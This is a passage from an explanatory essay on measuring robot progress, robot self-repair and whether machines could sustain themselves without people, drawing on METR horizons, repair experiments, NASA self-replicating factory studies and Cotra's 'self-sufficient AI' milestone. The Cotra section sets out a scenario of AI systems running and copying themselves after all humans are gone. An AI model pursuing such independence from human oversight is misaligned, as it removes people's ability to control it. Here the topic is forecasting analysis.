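Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can complete. If developers keep halving the rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. The table also shows how much a 50% horizon can overstate what a robot can do reliably. A robot that makes one error in 1,000 steps completes a 693-step task half the time, but an owner who needs 99% reliability can give it tasks of only ten steps.

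Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly. It predicts that 80% horizons should be about a third as long as 50% ones, but METR measured about a fifth, probably because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task consisted of equally risky steps, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all these tasks.

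Robots can often recover from a failure, contrary to the assumption that one failure ruins the task. A robot that drops a sock, for example, can pick it up again. If a robot makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and corrects nine errors in ten, uncorrected errors remain in only 0.1% of steps. The task length it can complete half the time then rises from 69 to 693 steps, the same gain as if it made a tenth as many errors and corrected none.

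The arm that moved a cube to a tray succeeded in about 60% of its attempts during continuous work, and a failure barely affected the next attempt. At that rate, it would complete a task of ten such steps 0.6% of the time with one try at each step, but 52% of the time with up to three. Extra tries help only if the step is still possible after a failure, which it isn't when the arm knocks the cube out of reach or a robot drops a glass and breaks it.

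It is also doubtful that the steps are independent, because small errors can build up until a later step becomes impossible. When that happens, the formula overestimates how far the robot will get. Whether a robot does better or worse than the formula predicts therefore depends on which errors it makes as well as how many.

Robot researchers already have a measure of length in steps. CALVIN, a simulated test, gives a robot chains of instructions, and its "average length" is the number completed in order before the first error, averaged over all chains, as *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. If every instruction succeeds with probability p, a chain of five has an expected score of

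$$p+p^2+p^3+p^4+p^5$$

When researchers moved CALVIN's blocks, one policy's score fell from 4.17 to 3.14. By this formula, its success rate per instruction fell from about 94% to 85%. The longest chain of instructions it could complete half the time would shrink from about 11 to four, a much larger proportional drop than in its score.

Such a count is not a time horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the human time used to measure a system's ability. Two instructions may count equally even if one takes a person two seconds and the other two minutes.

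### When the short task is the hard one

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. METR found that this isn't true of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On the fitted trend, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects this is because a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. It left the result out of its main comparison.

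For much physical work, the length of a task seems to be a poor guide to its difficulty. Rivière and Denain rated carrying a passenger through a building, which takes minutes, as "pilot deployment", but rated inserting small objects, which takes seconds, as only "significant limits in lab". A robot that can walk one kilometre can walk 100 by repeating the same steps, as long as its motors and batteries last.

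Requiring more precision can make a task much harder without adding much time. ManipulationNet's steel pegs fit their holes with gaps ranging from 3 to 0.02 millimetres. A person may need a few more seconds for the tightest hole, but a robot that fits the loosest peg every time may never fit the tightest. The same applies to force. Lifting a ripe tomato takes about as long as lifting a tennis ball, but a gripper has to limit its force to avoid crushing the tomato.

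A shorter time limit can even make a task harder. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot must cut the power after a motor stalls. A scripted controller does this in 1.59 seconds. The easy version allows 6.37 seconds, the medium version 3.56 and the hard version 1.99. All three require the same movements, so the task's length can't explain why they differ in difficulty.

Mistakes also tend to matter less in software tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. A time horizon measured on such tasks is a poor guide to work in which a single mistake can break a machine.

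### Is human time the right scale?

Even for software, the relation between time and difficulty is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relation with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and tested it by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting.

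Their curve predicted the results better than the straight line did. It is nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so length makes little difference in that range. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both tenfold jumps look equal on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and neither does ErnestScribbler (2026), who tested the effect of errors in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This suggests that rough human times would be good enough for a robotics trend, provided the errors don't grow systematically with task length.

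*How to game the METR plot* makes a stronger objection, that fitting a logistic curve almost guarantees steady exponential growth. The fit affects the size of each jump, but METR uses release dates only to plot the results, so the fit alone can't explain why improvements arrive at regular intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian write that for robots, "the best task annotation may not be human time". They propose checking any scale before using it. Among other things, the tasks should represent real work, the scale should mean the same thing for every task, and it should predict which tasks the systems fail. Human time could fail the second check because folding a shirt by hand may take a person a very different amount of time than folding it through a teleoperated robot. The evidence from pegs and power switches suggests it could also fail the third.

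Their method also works without human completion times. It gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimates both from which systems succeeded at which tasks. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model behind RoboArena, except that each policy is matched against tasks instead of other policies. For the software models, the estimated abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling.

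An ability score has no natural unit, so a rise of 1.2 would mean little to a warehouse owner. But researchers could link the score to whatever makes the task difficult. For peg insertion, they could report the tightest gap at which a robot succeeds in half its attempts. A fall from 1 millimetre to 0.1 would be easy to understand, and researchers could plot the gap against release dates, just as METR plots hours for software agents.

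### What a robot trend line would need

A general trend line would need a fixed set of physical tasks that take people from seconds to hours. For each task, researchers would record how long people take by hand and when controlling the same robot, along with the precision and force required. They would run every trial under the same rules for interventions, retries and time limits. They would also need to publish the result of each trial, because readers can't check from overall scores alone whether tasks that take people longer are harder for robots.

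The same laboratory would then have to test several generations of policies, and retest the old ones to find out whether worn grippers or new cameras had changed the scores. ArmnetBench made a small start by comparing π0.5 with its predecessor π0, but two policies and 12 short tasks can't show whether progress is steady or how success changes with task length.

The main obstacle is the robot time needed for testing. METR can in theory finish its roughly 1,000 runs for a new model in about a day, though checking them takes a week or two. A robot laboratory might use 100 tasks, with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from ten seconds to three hours, and try each task six times. If the robot worked at human speed and each reset took five minutes, testing one policy would take about 307 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. Testing ten policies on one robot would take a year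 and a half.

Scoring partial progress would give more information per trial. *ACAP* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, has people score physical progress from 0 to 100, then averages the best score so far over 30 minutes. A robot that reaches 50 points after ten minutes and 100 after twenty averages 50, while one that makes no progress until it finishes at minute 29 averages about 3. This measure can detect improvement long before a robot completes the whole task. It shouldn't replace the success rate, because RoboDojo's policies often completed early steps and then failed.

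A trend line for a single job would be much easier to produce. If Weave and Physical Intelligence published the date and size of every drop in remote interventions per load of laundry, for a similar mix of clothes and at a stated speed, they would have a trend line like Tesla's but based on better data. It would apply only to laundry, but a few dozen such lines for different jobs would show whether robots are improving at similar rates across physical jobs or have barely improved at some.

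## Can robots maintain and repair themselves?

Among the jobs that could be tracked separately over time, repair would be the best measure of self-sufficiency. A fleet of robots that sorts parcels perfectly but can't fix its own machines will gradually lose them as they break down.

### Why repair is a demanding test

Developers can record a parcel robot making the same movement thousands of times, but faults are harder to practise on because they vary widely and each one is rare. In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, Figure reports that running more robots for longer exposed failures it had not seen in a small fleet. Its engineers have dealt with the common faults and are now working through a "long tail" of unusual ones.

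The robot also has to find the cause before it takes anything apart. A limp wrist could mean a worn motor, a broken wire, a loose connector or a software error. Suppose one of ten modules is faulty, and the robot replaces them in random order until the wrist works. It will replace 5.5 modules on average. If each replacement has a 5% chance of damaging something else, the robot will cause new damage about 24% of the time, compared with 5% if it had identified the faulty module first.

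The robot must also do the physical work, often on worn parts in tight spaces. Screws strip, plastic clips snap and cables stiffen, and design drawings don't show this wear and damage. Mistakes can be harder to undo than in parcel handling, where a robot can usually pick up what it drops. Shearing off a screw, for example, makes the next repair attempt harder.

The table breaks a repair into seven steps, using a worn wrist motor as the example:

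| Step | What the robot must do | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that the wrist moves late | Carry on until the motor seizes |
| Diagnose | Tell a worn motor from a loose connector | Condemn a good motor |
| Fetch | Bring the right motor and tools | Bring a similar motor for another joint |
| Disassemble | Remove the cover, screws and cables | Strip a screw |
| Replace | Seat the new motor | Misalign the shaft |
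| Reassemble | Reconnect the cables and close the cover | Pinch a cable |
| Verify | Run the wrist under load, and check it again later | Stop after one good movement |

If a repair took seven steps and a robot succeeded at each one 95% of the time, with independent failures, it would complete about 70% of repairs. Most demonstrations so far cover only a few of the steps in a repair, and people have usually diagnosed the fault in advance.

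### Charging, swapping batteries and leaving the floor

Recharging is the easiest kind of self-maintenance and doesn't require hands. Figure's robots charge through their feet by standing on a wireless pad, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026). A full charge takes about an hour, and a charged robot leaves the dock as one with a low battery arrives. This account relies on Figure's chief executive, but the company's 200-hour livestream, in which the robots took turns at the belt, makes it believable. The robots only had to find docks that people had installed.

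Swapping a battery is faster than charging it and slightly closer to a repair, because the robot replaces a part. The Chinese company UBTech claims that its Walker S2 humanoid notices when its battery is low, walks to a station and swaps the battery in under three minutes, according to The Rundown's *Robot swaps its own battery, works 24/7*. If a battery lasts four hours, an hour of charging would keep a robot out of work 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for a three-minute swap. But the robot can detect a low battery with a gauge, and UBTech designed the robot, battery and station to fit together. The robot would have neither advantage when replacing a worn motor.

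When a fault makes a Figure robot leave its station, it walks to a "triage area", according to RoboHorizon, which again relies on the chief executive. The company reported no hardware problems during the 200-hour run, according to heise online, so the run did not test this method on broken hardware. The method also works only if the robot can still walk, so something else would have to carry away a robot with a failed leg.

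Figure reports that its diagnostic software can trace a fault to its cause in minutes, and that a robot can keep working at reduced performance after a minor fault. Figure has also built a field-service system, with tools for servicing robots at customers' sites and in homes, and procedures for recalling them. The company doesn't describe robots doing this servicing, so people presumably do it.

### Walking on a broken leg

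Some robots can adapt to damage that nobody has repaired. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), a robot starts with a precomputed map of thousands of possible behaviours and how well each should work. After the robot is damaged, it tries a promising behaviour, measures the result and uses it to choose the next one. In less than two minutes, it finds a way to keep moving, without working out what is broken. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) removed the need to return the robot to its starting point between tries. The damaged robots recovered most of their ability to walk among obstacles while continuing their task.

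Newer controllers adapt while the robot walks. *LocoFormer* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot with one knee locked walked on its other three legs. A robot whose lower legs had been cut off started walking on its knees after tens of seconds, though its training had never included this. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tested a robot with the joints of one front leg restricted to 30% of their normal range. The robot used that leg as a crutch, while a controller that couldn't adapt failed. At 10% of the range, with a five-kilogram load, the robot lasted longer and went further with the adaptive controller than with the other one.

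A legged robot with an arm must keep the arm steady while it limps. In simulation, the controller in *FT-WBC* (2026) kept such a robot going in an average of 91.1% of episodes when one joint locked. Faults in the lower legs were the hardest to handle because they affect both support and foot clearance.

These results are good evidence that legged robots can survive a sudden, clear-cut fault. However, the researchers chose the faults, and a gear that slips only under load may be harder to adapt to than a locked knee. Adaptation also leaves the leg broken, and the other legs carry more of the weight. It is most useful for getting a robot to a workshop or keeping it at work until a spare part arrives. The controller in the crutch experiment also estimates its own joint limits and load, which a repair system could use for diagnosis.

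### Screws and fingers

In an early demonstration in 2019, a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, worked on its own body. *A Mechanical Screwing Tool for 2-Finger Parallel Grippers* (2020) cites the original paper, whose title outlines the method. The robot used its own design data to calculate exactly where its screws were, and searched for a sequence of grips on the screwdriver that would let it tighten them. Using design data means the robot doesn't have to find the screws by sight, but the data can't show which screw has come loose or whether its thread is damaged.

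Fastening is still difficult for a general-purpose AI model without a ready-made skill. In one apparently simulated test in *HexaShell* (2026), a coding agent had to make a robot screw three nuts onto bolts. It fastened two, but turned the third 1,590 degrees clockwise and 1,760 degrees counter-clockwise over 16 turns, leaving it 170 degrees looser than it began. The agent measured the nut's height and noticed that it wasn't moving down, but wrongly suspected that the bolt was turning too. One run is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a robot can use up all its time trying to fix the wrong problem.

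The best-known case of one robot repairing another is a 2024 video of two arms fitting a new gripper finger to a different model of robot (New Atlas, *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots*). The arms worked autonomously, and the video was a single continuous shot. According to *ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson and colleagues, 2024), the arms pull the old finger out of a slot, pick up the spare, turn it the right way round and insert it with millimetre precision. The arm that isn't holding the finger points its wrist camera at the slot for a better view, and the policy retries if the finger doesn't go in.

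The policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 89%), each limited to 80 seconds. It had learned from 5,247 demonstrations of this one job, and it failed when the spare lay upside down, a position that was rare in the training data. The arms did not have to decide whether the finger needed replacing or search for the spare, which was lying on the table. There were no screws or cables to remove. The demonstration therefore covers a simple form of three of the seven steps: disassembly, replacement and reassembly.

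The number of demonstrations is a bigger obstacle than the 75%. Figure makes more than ten types of actuator, the motor units that move a robot's joints. If replacing each type took as many demonstrations as the finger did, ten types would take more than 52,000, not counting cables, sensors and circuit boards. Better pretraining should reduce the number, as it has for household tasks. Makers can also reduce it by using fewer types of part.

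### A robot made of identical parts

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) at Columbia University built robots from a single type of part, a motorised bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars form a pyramid that crawls by changing shape, and a seventh serves as a walking stick.

In the repair experiment, the walking stick runs low on power. The pyramid attaches to a spare bar on the ground, and the old stick retracts its magnets, drops off and rolls away. The pyramid then topples twice to get into position, picks up the spare and moves on. The sequence takes a little over six minutes and closely matches the definition of self-repair in *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017), which is to detect the failed module, eject it and replace it.

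However, a person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The pyramid also needed a slope built by the team to pick up the spare. The "dead" bar still had enough power to let go, but one with a broken motor might have stayed attached. In a related test, one pyramid helped to assemble another by lifting flat bars into shape, which worked in three of ten attempts after the team had finished adjusting the set-up.

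The experiment is good evidence that design can make a robot almost trivial to take apart and reassemble, since magnets replace screws and any spare fits anywhere. But the robot can do little except crawl. Each bar costs more than $200 in materials, and joints become more likely to fail as more bars meet at one point. A humanoid hand needs small, specialised parts, so its makers can apply the same design principle only partly, for example by using the same motor in several joints.

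### Who repairs humanoids today?

Commercial humanoids still depend on engineers for repairs. Engadget's *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs* describes a van that GMO Internet Group introduced in Tokyo in September 2026. The van carries engineers, diagnostic equipment, tools, spare parts and a spare humanoid. If the engineers can't fix a robot on the spot, the spare takes over its job and the van carries the broken one to a workshop. GMO started the service because sending damaged robots away had interrupted customers' work. It has one van, which serves only robots deployed by GMO's own robotics business.

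The term "self-repairing" can also refer to repairs by people. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses it for a robot that asks its owner for help and talks them through the repair. *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026) describes the experiment, in which people connected ten numbered wires by following spoken instructions that depended on whether a sticker was blue or green. A lamp confirmed a correct repair. This approach could save an owner a visit from a technician, but the robot would still need a person there to do the repair.

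The amount of repair work depends on how long parts last, and reliable figures are scarce. Figure AI describes its robot's hardware failures at BMW as "minimal" but doesn't give a number. Just over 80% of its new robots pass the final factory tests the first time, which suggests that repairs start in the factory. *RBO Hand 3* (2022) describes a soft research hand designed so that a person can replace a finger in ten minutes. It reports that there have been too few failures to estimate the finger's average life. Ten failures would be enough to estimate it to within a factor of about two.

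Small differences in component life matter because robots have so many components. Figure had made more than 9,000 actuators by the time it had delivered 350 robots, or roughly 25 per robot. If each actuator lasted 20,000 hours on average, a robot would have an actuator failure about every 800 hours, and a hundred robots working 20 hours a day would need two or three actuators replaced daily. The 20,000-hour lifetime is only an illustration, but a fleet could clearly need frequent repairs even if every part were reliable.

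### Robots as data-centre technicians

Data centres suit trials of robotic maintenance because they hold rows of thousands of similar machines that report many of their own faults. Meta is testing several robots there, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) and Bai's *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (2026), which both draw on a WIRED investigation. In Iowa, a pair of two-armed robots has been working on network cables since June 2025, under human supervision and more slowly than people. Other robots are reseating components in Ohio, and Meta is assessing whether a robotic arm can switch servers off and on.

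Some buildings already use a much simpler device, a mechanical finger that presses a power button on a remote operator's command. Meta also uses a wheeled inventory robot to look for faults, but its greyscale camera can't tell a green warning light from a red one, so a person has to check some of the lights. Someone also has to open the doors and steer the robot by remote control to move it to another building.

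One technician estimates that a successful robot could take over up to 80% of some people's workload. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't do the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, whose company is developing competing machines, told WIRED there had been many pilots but "no provable working solution". Her scepticism is more credible because she has a commercial interest in the field.

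Microsoft's *Project Silica robot picking* describes a laboratory robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 system. Another laboratory robot pushes cables aside with a chopstick-like tool in one arm while a second arm inserts a part. Microsoft claims a high success rate for the connectors but gives no figure.

In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler job, in which a robot arm had to unplug a fibre-optic cable, brush its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The best policy succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 36% for one with a single camera. Each phase took about 100 demonstrations, far fewer than the finger replacement. But the board was otherwise empty, because the gripper was too clumsy to work among neighbouring cables. Data centres aim to be available more than 99.99% of the time, which allows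 less than 53 minutes of downtime a year, and a robot that fails about one cleaning in four could quickly exceed that limit.

The other option is to redesign the equipment. A former Meta employee told WIRED that data-centre hardware has always been designed for human hands, so that every fix takes five minutes, and that changing this will take time. In orbit, there would be no technicians to make repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses a model to estimate that an orbital data centre would need about 70 part replacements per megawatt each year, or one every five days. The study calls for standard connectors, radiators that robots can replace in sections, and "robots that can recover other robots". Even with these changes, the largest data centre it considers would need technical staff.

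Factory equipment, by contrast, is varied, and much of it is old. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (Ruhe, Harlacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-armed station for repairing industrial controllers, operator panels and the drives that power motors. The station uses a device's design files to work out the order in which parts come off, the tools required and what to check at each stage. It also has a fallback for damaged screws and lets a person take over remotely. The design is based on three representative devices. The station is closer to real repair than most demonstrations because it plans for damage and decides what to do based on a part's condition. However, it depends on design files, and a person or another machine still has to remove the faulty controller from the factory line and bring it to the station.

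### What existing tests cover

Several standard tests measure the hand skills that repair requires. NIST has designed a series of inexpensive assembly boards, three for small parts and a fourth for flexible cables. He, Laufer and their team first solved the cable board with conventional programming. Their system worked only if each connector hung within five centimetres of its socket, and it was sensitive to lighting. Even switching to a similar connector with a different number of contacts required substantial reprogramming.

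They then designed three boards of their own. Besides the data-centre board, they made one for car wiring, which has lights that confirm an electrical connection and some sockets behind walls. On the third, a robot assembles a gearbox with nine bolts and earns points if the bolts are tight, the gears mesh and the mechanism turns freely. These checks are good because they test whether the product works rather than whether it looks finished. The team has published results only for the data-centre board.

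Disassembly gets less attention than assembly. *WorkBenchMark* (2026) has 400 simulated assembly tasks with large LEGO bricks, with disassembly tasks planned for later. Its included method already works out how to build an object by planning how to take it apart, but clean plastic bricks are much easier to remove than rusted bolts.

A robot could get full marks on all of these boards without finding a fault, because the parts are new, the instructions specify the job, and testing usually ends when the last part is in place. Progress on them would still be welcome, since Rivière and Denain gave low grades to both cable connection and furniture assembly.

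### What a repair benchmark would have to specify

A repair test should give the robot a broken machine without telling it what is wrong. An independent team could take 30 identical robot arms, put one fault in each of 25 and leave five alone. The healthy arms are needed because a robot that replaced a motor every time would otherwise appear good at finding bad motors. The faults should come from service records, and several should share a symptom, such as a weak wrist caused by either a bad motor or a loose plug. Developers could practise on other faults but shouldn't know which faults are in the test.

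The robot should have to use ordinary tools and a normal parts store that includes similar parts that don't fit and perhaps a defective spare. Nobody should loosen a screw, move a cable or lay the spare on the table beforehand. Any such help during the test should count as an intervention. In a test of self-maintenance, the broken arms should be the same model as the robot repairing them.

Technicians should repair an identical set of arms to show which faults are repairable and how long the repairs take. For both the robots and the technicians, testers should record whether the diagnosis was right, how many spare parts each repair used, and whether it caused new damage. A robot that replaces an entire arm to fix a wrist has restored the machine, but a fleet may not be able to afford such repairs.

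Finally, the repaired arms should go back to work for at least 100 hours, alongside arms that never broke. Many bad repairs, such as a half-tightened screw or a pinched cable, would pass a first check but fail under vibration. Even if all 25 repairs lasted, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, so the test would need repeating with new faults. The test also would not address where the spare parts come from. That is a question of closure, the share of its own needs that a production system can make for itself.

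## What would machines need to keep going without people?

A robot that can fit a new wrist motor still depends on whoever makes the motor. The motor factory needs copper wire, magnets, bearings and electricity. These come from other factories, mines and power stations, and people work in all of them.

### A self-sufficient AI population

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) requires a self-sufficient AI population to be able to keep running and making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra proposed this milestone in January 2026 because people use "artificial general intelligence" so loosely that some think it already exists. Nobody would seriously argue that today's AI systems could keep going without people.

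The machines' most urgent job would be to keep the power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips, and replace whatever wore out. At first, the AI systems could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more hardware, so robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. As growth continued, materials and energy sources would run short, and the systems would have to make scientific discoveries to find substitutes. Cotra adds that they might also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

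A power grid without maintenance could fail within days or weeks, but many chips would last for years. AI systems that could run power stations and nothing else might therefore keep running for the first year without people, so lasting a year would not show that they were self-sufficient.

Under this definition, self-sufficiency also depends on whether companies have deployed the technology they have. Suppose AI could operate robots well enough to build and maintain power stations, but utilities still employed people for that work. If those people died, the AI systems might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. In that case, the AI population would not be self-sufficient, though it could have been if utilities had installed the robots earlier.

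Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as they can, because automation would be faster and cheaper. In her view, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay them by a couple of years at most. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her in an important way, but forecasts of AI's capabilities alone would not show it.

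The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects long delays. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discuss Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches along pavements. Six years before the debate, the robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee suspects that repair work and thin profit margins held them back. Chip makers have much more to gain from automation than lunch services do, so a short delay is more plausible for them, though less so for the thousands of ordinary suppliers they depend on.

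### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People would probably leave this work gradually. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross along the way. She uses farming as an example, and the tonnages here illustrate the thresholds for a district that now grows 100 tonnes of wheat:

| Threshold | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
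| Adequacy | Output without people is above zero | Machines alone grow 1 tonne |
| Parity | Removing the AIs costs more output than removing the people | Machines alone grow 60 tonnes, people without AI grow 50 |
| Supremacy | Removing the people raises output | Machines alone grow 105 tonnes |

Farming has not reached adequacy. If people stopped all farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and the harvest would be zero, just as it would have been in the year 1000. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because the harvest depends on both people and machines. Machines can therefore be almost indispensable to a sector without being able to run any of it without people.

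Parity depends on what disappears along with the AIs. If farmers kept ordinary tractors, they might lose little of their harvest, so AI systems would have to grow nearly a full harvest by themselves to match them. But if every tractor relied on AI, removing the AIs would leave farmers with hand tools and a harvest of less than 10 tonnes. AI systems could then reach parity by growing that same amount, even though it would be disastrously small for anyone who had to live on it.

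Machines have already passed supremacy in chess. A person working with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting every move their own program suggests, so the person adds cost without improving the play.

Adequacy matters most for survival, but it is hard to observe because nobody has a reason to test for it. The first machines to reach it would farm so badly that, to test them, the district would have to keep everyone off the land for a season and lose 99 tonnes of wheat. Even then, one harvest would not be enough to tell, since the machines might have used diesel, seed and spare parts that people had left in the barn. Cotra is unsure even about AI research, where a test would need only computers. She thinks teams of AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if all human researchers stopped work, but she would not be very surprised if AI had already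 reached adequacy there. She also expects a period when people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether those jobs are indispensable.

A sector can also look adequate while depending on people who work outside it. For example, a farm without farmers passes the test even if people make its tractors. Cotra therefore pays special attention to AI production, a sector that includes chips, the machines that make chips, power plants and everything else AI systems need to run.

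Adequacy in AI production would still fall short of self-sufficiency if machines wore out faster than other machines could replace them. Suppose a robot works for 10,000 hours before it wears out, and that mining the materials, making the parts, and assembling and repairing one robot takes 12,000 hours of robot work. Even if the robots could do every job, their number would shrink until none were left. If the total fell to 8,000 hours, each robot could replace itself and have 2,000 hours left for work on power stations and chips, and for building additional robots.

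### NASA's self-copying factory

Engineers studied this problem long before modern AI. In the summer of 1980, NASA brought 65 people to the University of Santa Clara in California to study automation in space. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the organisers had decided to avoid the controversial subject of machines that copy themselves. In the third week NASA's head, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted that they cover it, and four participants formed a team to do so.

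Frosch was interested because copying leads to exponential growth. A NASA working group had estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while 100 tons of machinery that could copy itself would take less than 20 years. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe one of the resulting designs, a lunar factory. Robots dig up soil, one section of the factory extracts the chemical elements, another makes parts, and a third assembles them into machines, including more of the factory. NASA chose not to fund the idea.

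To copy itself without any deliveries, the factory would need complete closure. The team's report appeared in a volume edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), *Replicating Systems Concepts*, and its section *Feasibility* divides closure into three parts:

| Closure | What the system must do itself | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | Make every part from the materials around it | It cannot make ball bearings |
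| Energy | Produce enough energy in a usable form | It cannot build new power stations |
| Information | Control every process | Only human technicians know the right machine settings |

Engineers often measure matter closure by mass. If a factory makes a share c of the mass it needs, each imported kilogram supports this many kilograms of output:

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

At 90% closure, each imported kilogram supports 10 kilograms of output, and at 96% it supports 25. *Feasibility* cites studies that considered 90% to 96% attainable in space, though for factories that did not copy themselves. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) estimates 70% for a small spacecraft based on near-term technology, or only 3.3 kilograms of output per imported kilogram. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) assumes 95% to 99%, or 20 to 100 kilograms. All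 these figures are estimates for designs that nobody has built.

High closure reduces the imports each new factory needs, but growth still ends soon after imports stop. Suppose a 100-tonne factory has a stock of 1,000 tonnes of imported parts. At 96% closure, each new factory needs 4 tonnes of them, so the stock is enough for 250 more factories, or about eight doublings. At 99.9%, each needs 0.1 tonnes, so the stock is enough for 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Importing a fortieth as much per factory adds only five doublings. In Cotra's scenario, all deliveries from people stop on the first day.

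### Why the last few per cent are so hard

A factory usually imports the parts that are hardest to make. The NASA team called these "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Borgue and Hein's spacecraft also has to bring its microchips from Earth. For AI systems, a lack of chips would be the worst gap. Most of a data centre's mass is concrete, steel, copper and cooling equipment, so machines that could make all of this but no chips might reach 99% closure by mass. The AI systems would still have nothing to run on once the old chips failed.

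The last few per cent of a machine's material can require far more soil than the rest, because some elements are rare. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, and the NASA team assumed that a factory could extract 93% of each element. A kilogram of machinery that is half iron therefore requires about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron. If it is also 1% copper, the copper requires about 750 kilograms of soil, because copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil.

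*Feasibility* extends this calculation to whole systems. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product was enough for 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a lunar factory designed around 18 elements, and almost 3,000 for a system that used 84 elements in the proportions American industry does. Designers can therefore make closure much easier by choosing common materials. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, but they are spread across many countries, so the machines would also have to run distant mines and the transport between them.

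*Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses that a self-replicating factory must make all its own parts and the tools that make them. Those tools contain new parts, which may need more tools. If each kind of part requires half a new kind on average, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds ends up with 2,000. If each requires 0.9, it ends up with 10,000, and if each requires one or more, the list never ends. The list can end, because human industry makes all its own machines, but the NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

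### A printer that prints printer parts

RepRap is a 3D printer designed to make parts for more RepRaps. Jones, Haufe and colleagues report in *RepRap* (2011) that the first copy worked as well as its parent. In May 2008, the copy printed its first part, a belt tensioner for itself, in 20 minutes.

The printer makes 48% of its own parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13% including them, so a closure figure means little unless it states which parts were counted. People supply the rest, including the motors and electronics, and assemble the copy. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) thought that tools for printing resin, conductive metal and flexible plastic could raise the share to 94%. He expected motors, cables and some electronics to remain out of reach until the far future.

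There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and about 4,500 machines based on the design two and a half years later, equivalent to ten doublings. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the machines had come from other RepRaps, so this growth is not proof of successful replication. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any owners print printers, because mass-produced ones are much cheaper.

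RepRap's inventors never wanted it to be independent of people. They compared it to a flower that rewards bees with nectar for pollinating it, because RepRap rewards the people who help it reproduce with useful printed objects. RepRap is therefore weak evidence about how much closure engineers could achieve if they tried, but better evidence about incentives. While people sell a part cheaply, nobody gains much from a machine that can make it, so profit alone may not lead to full closure.

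### Factories with the lights off

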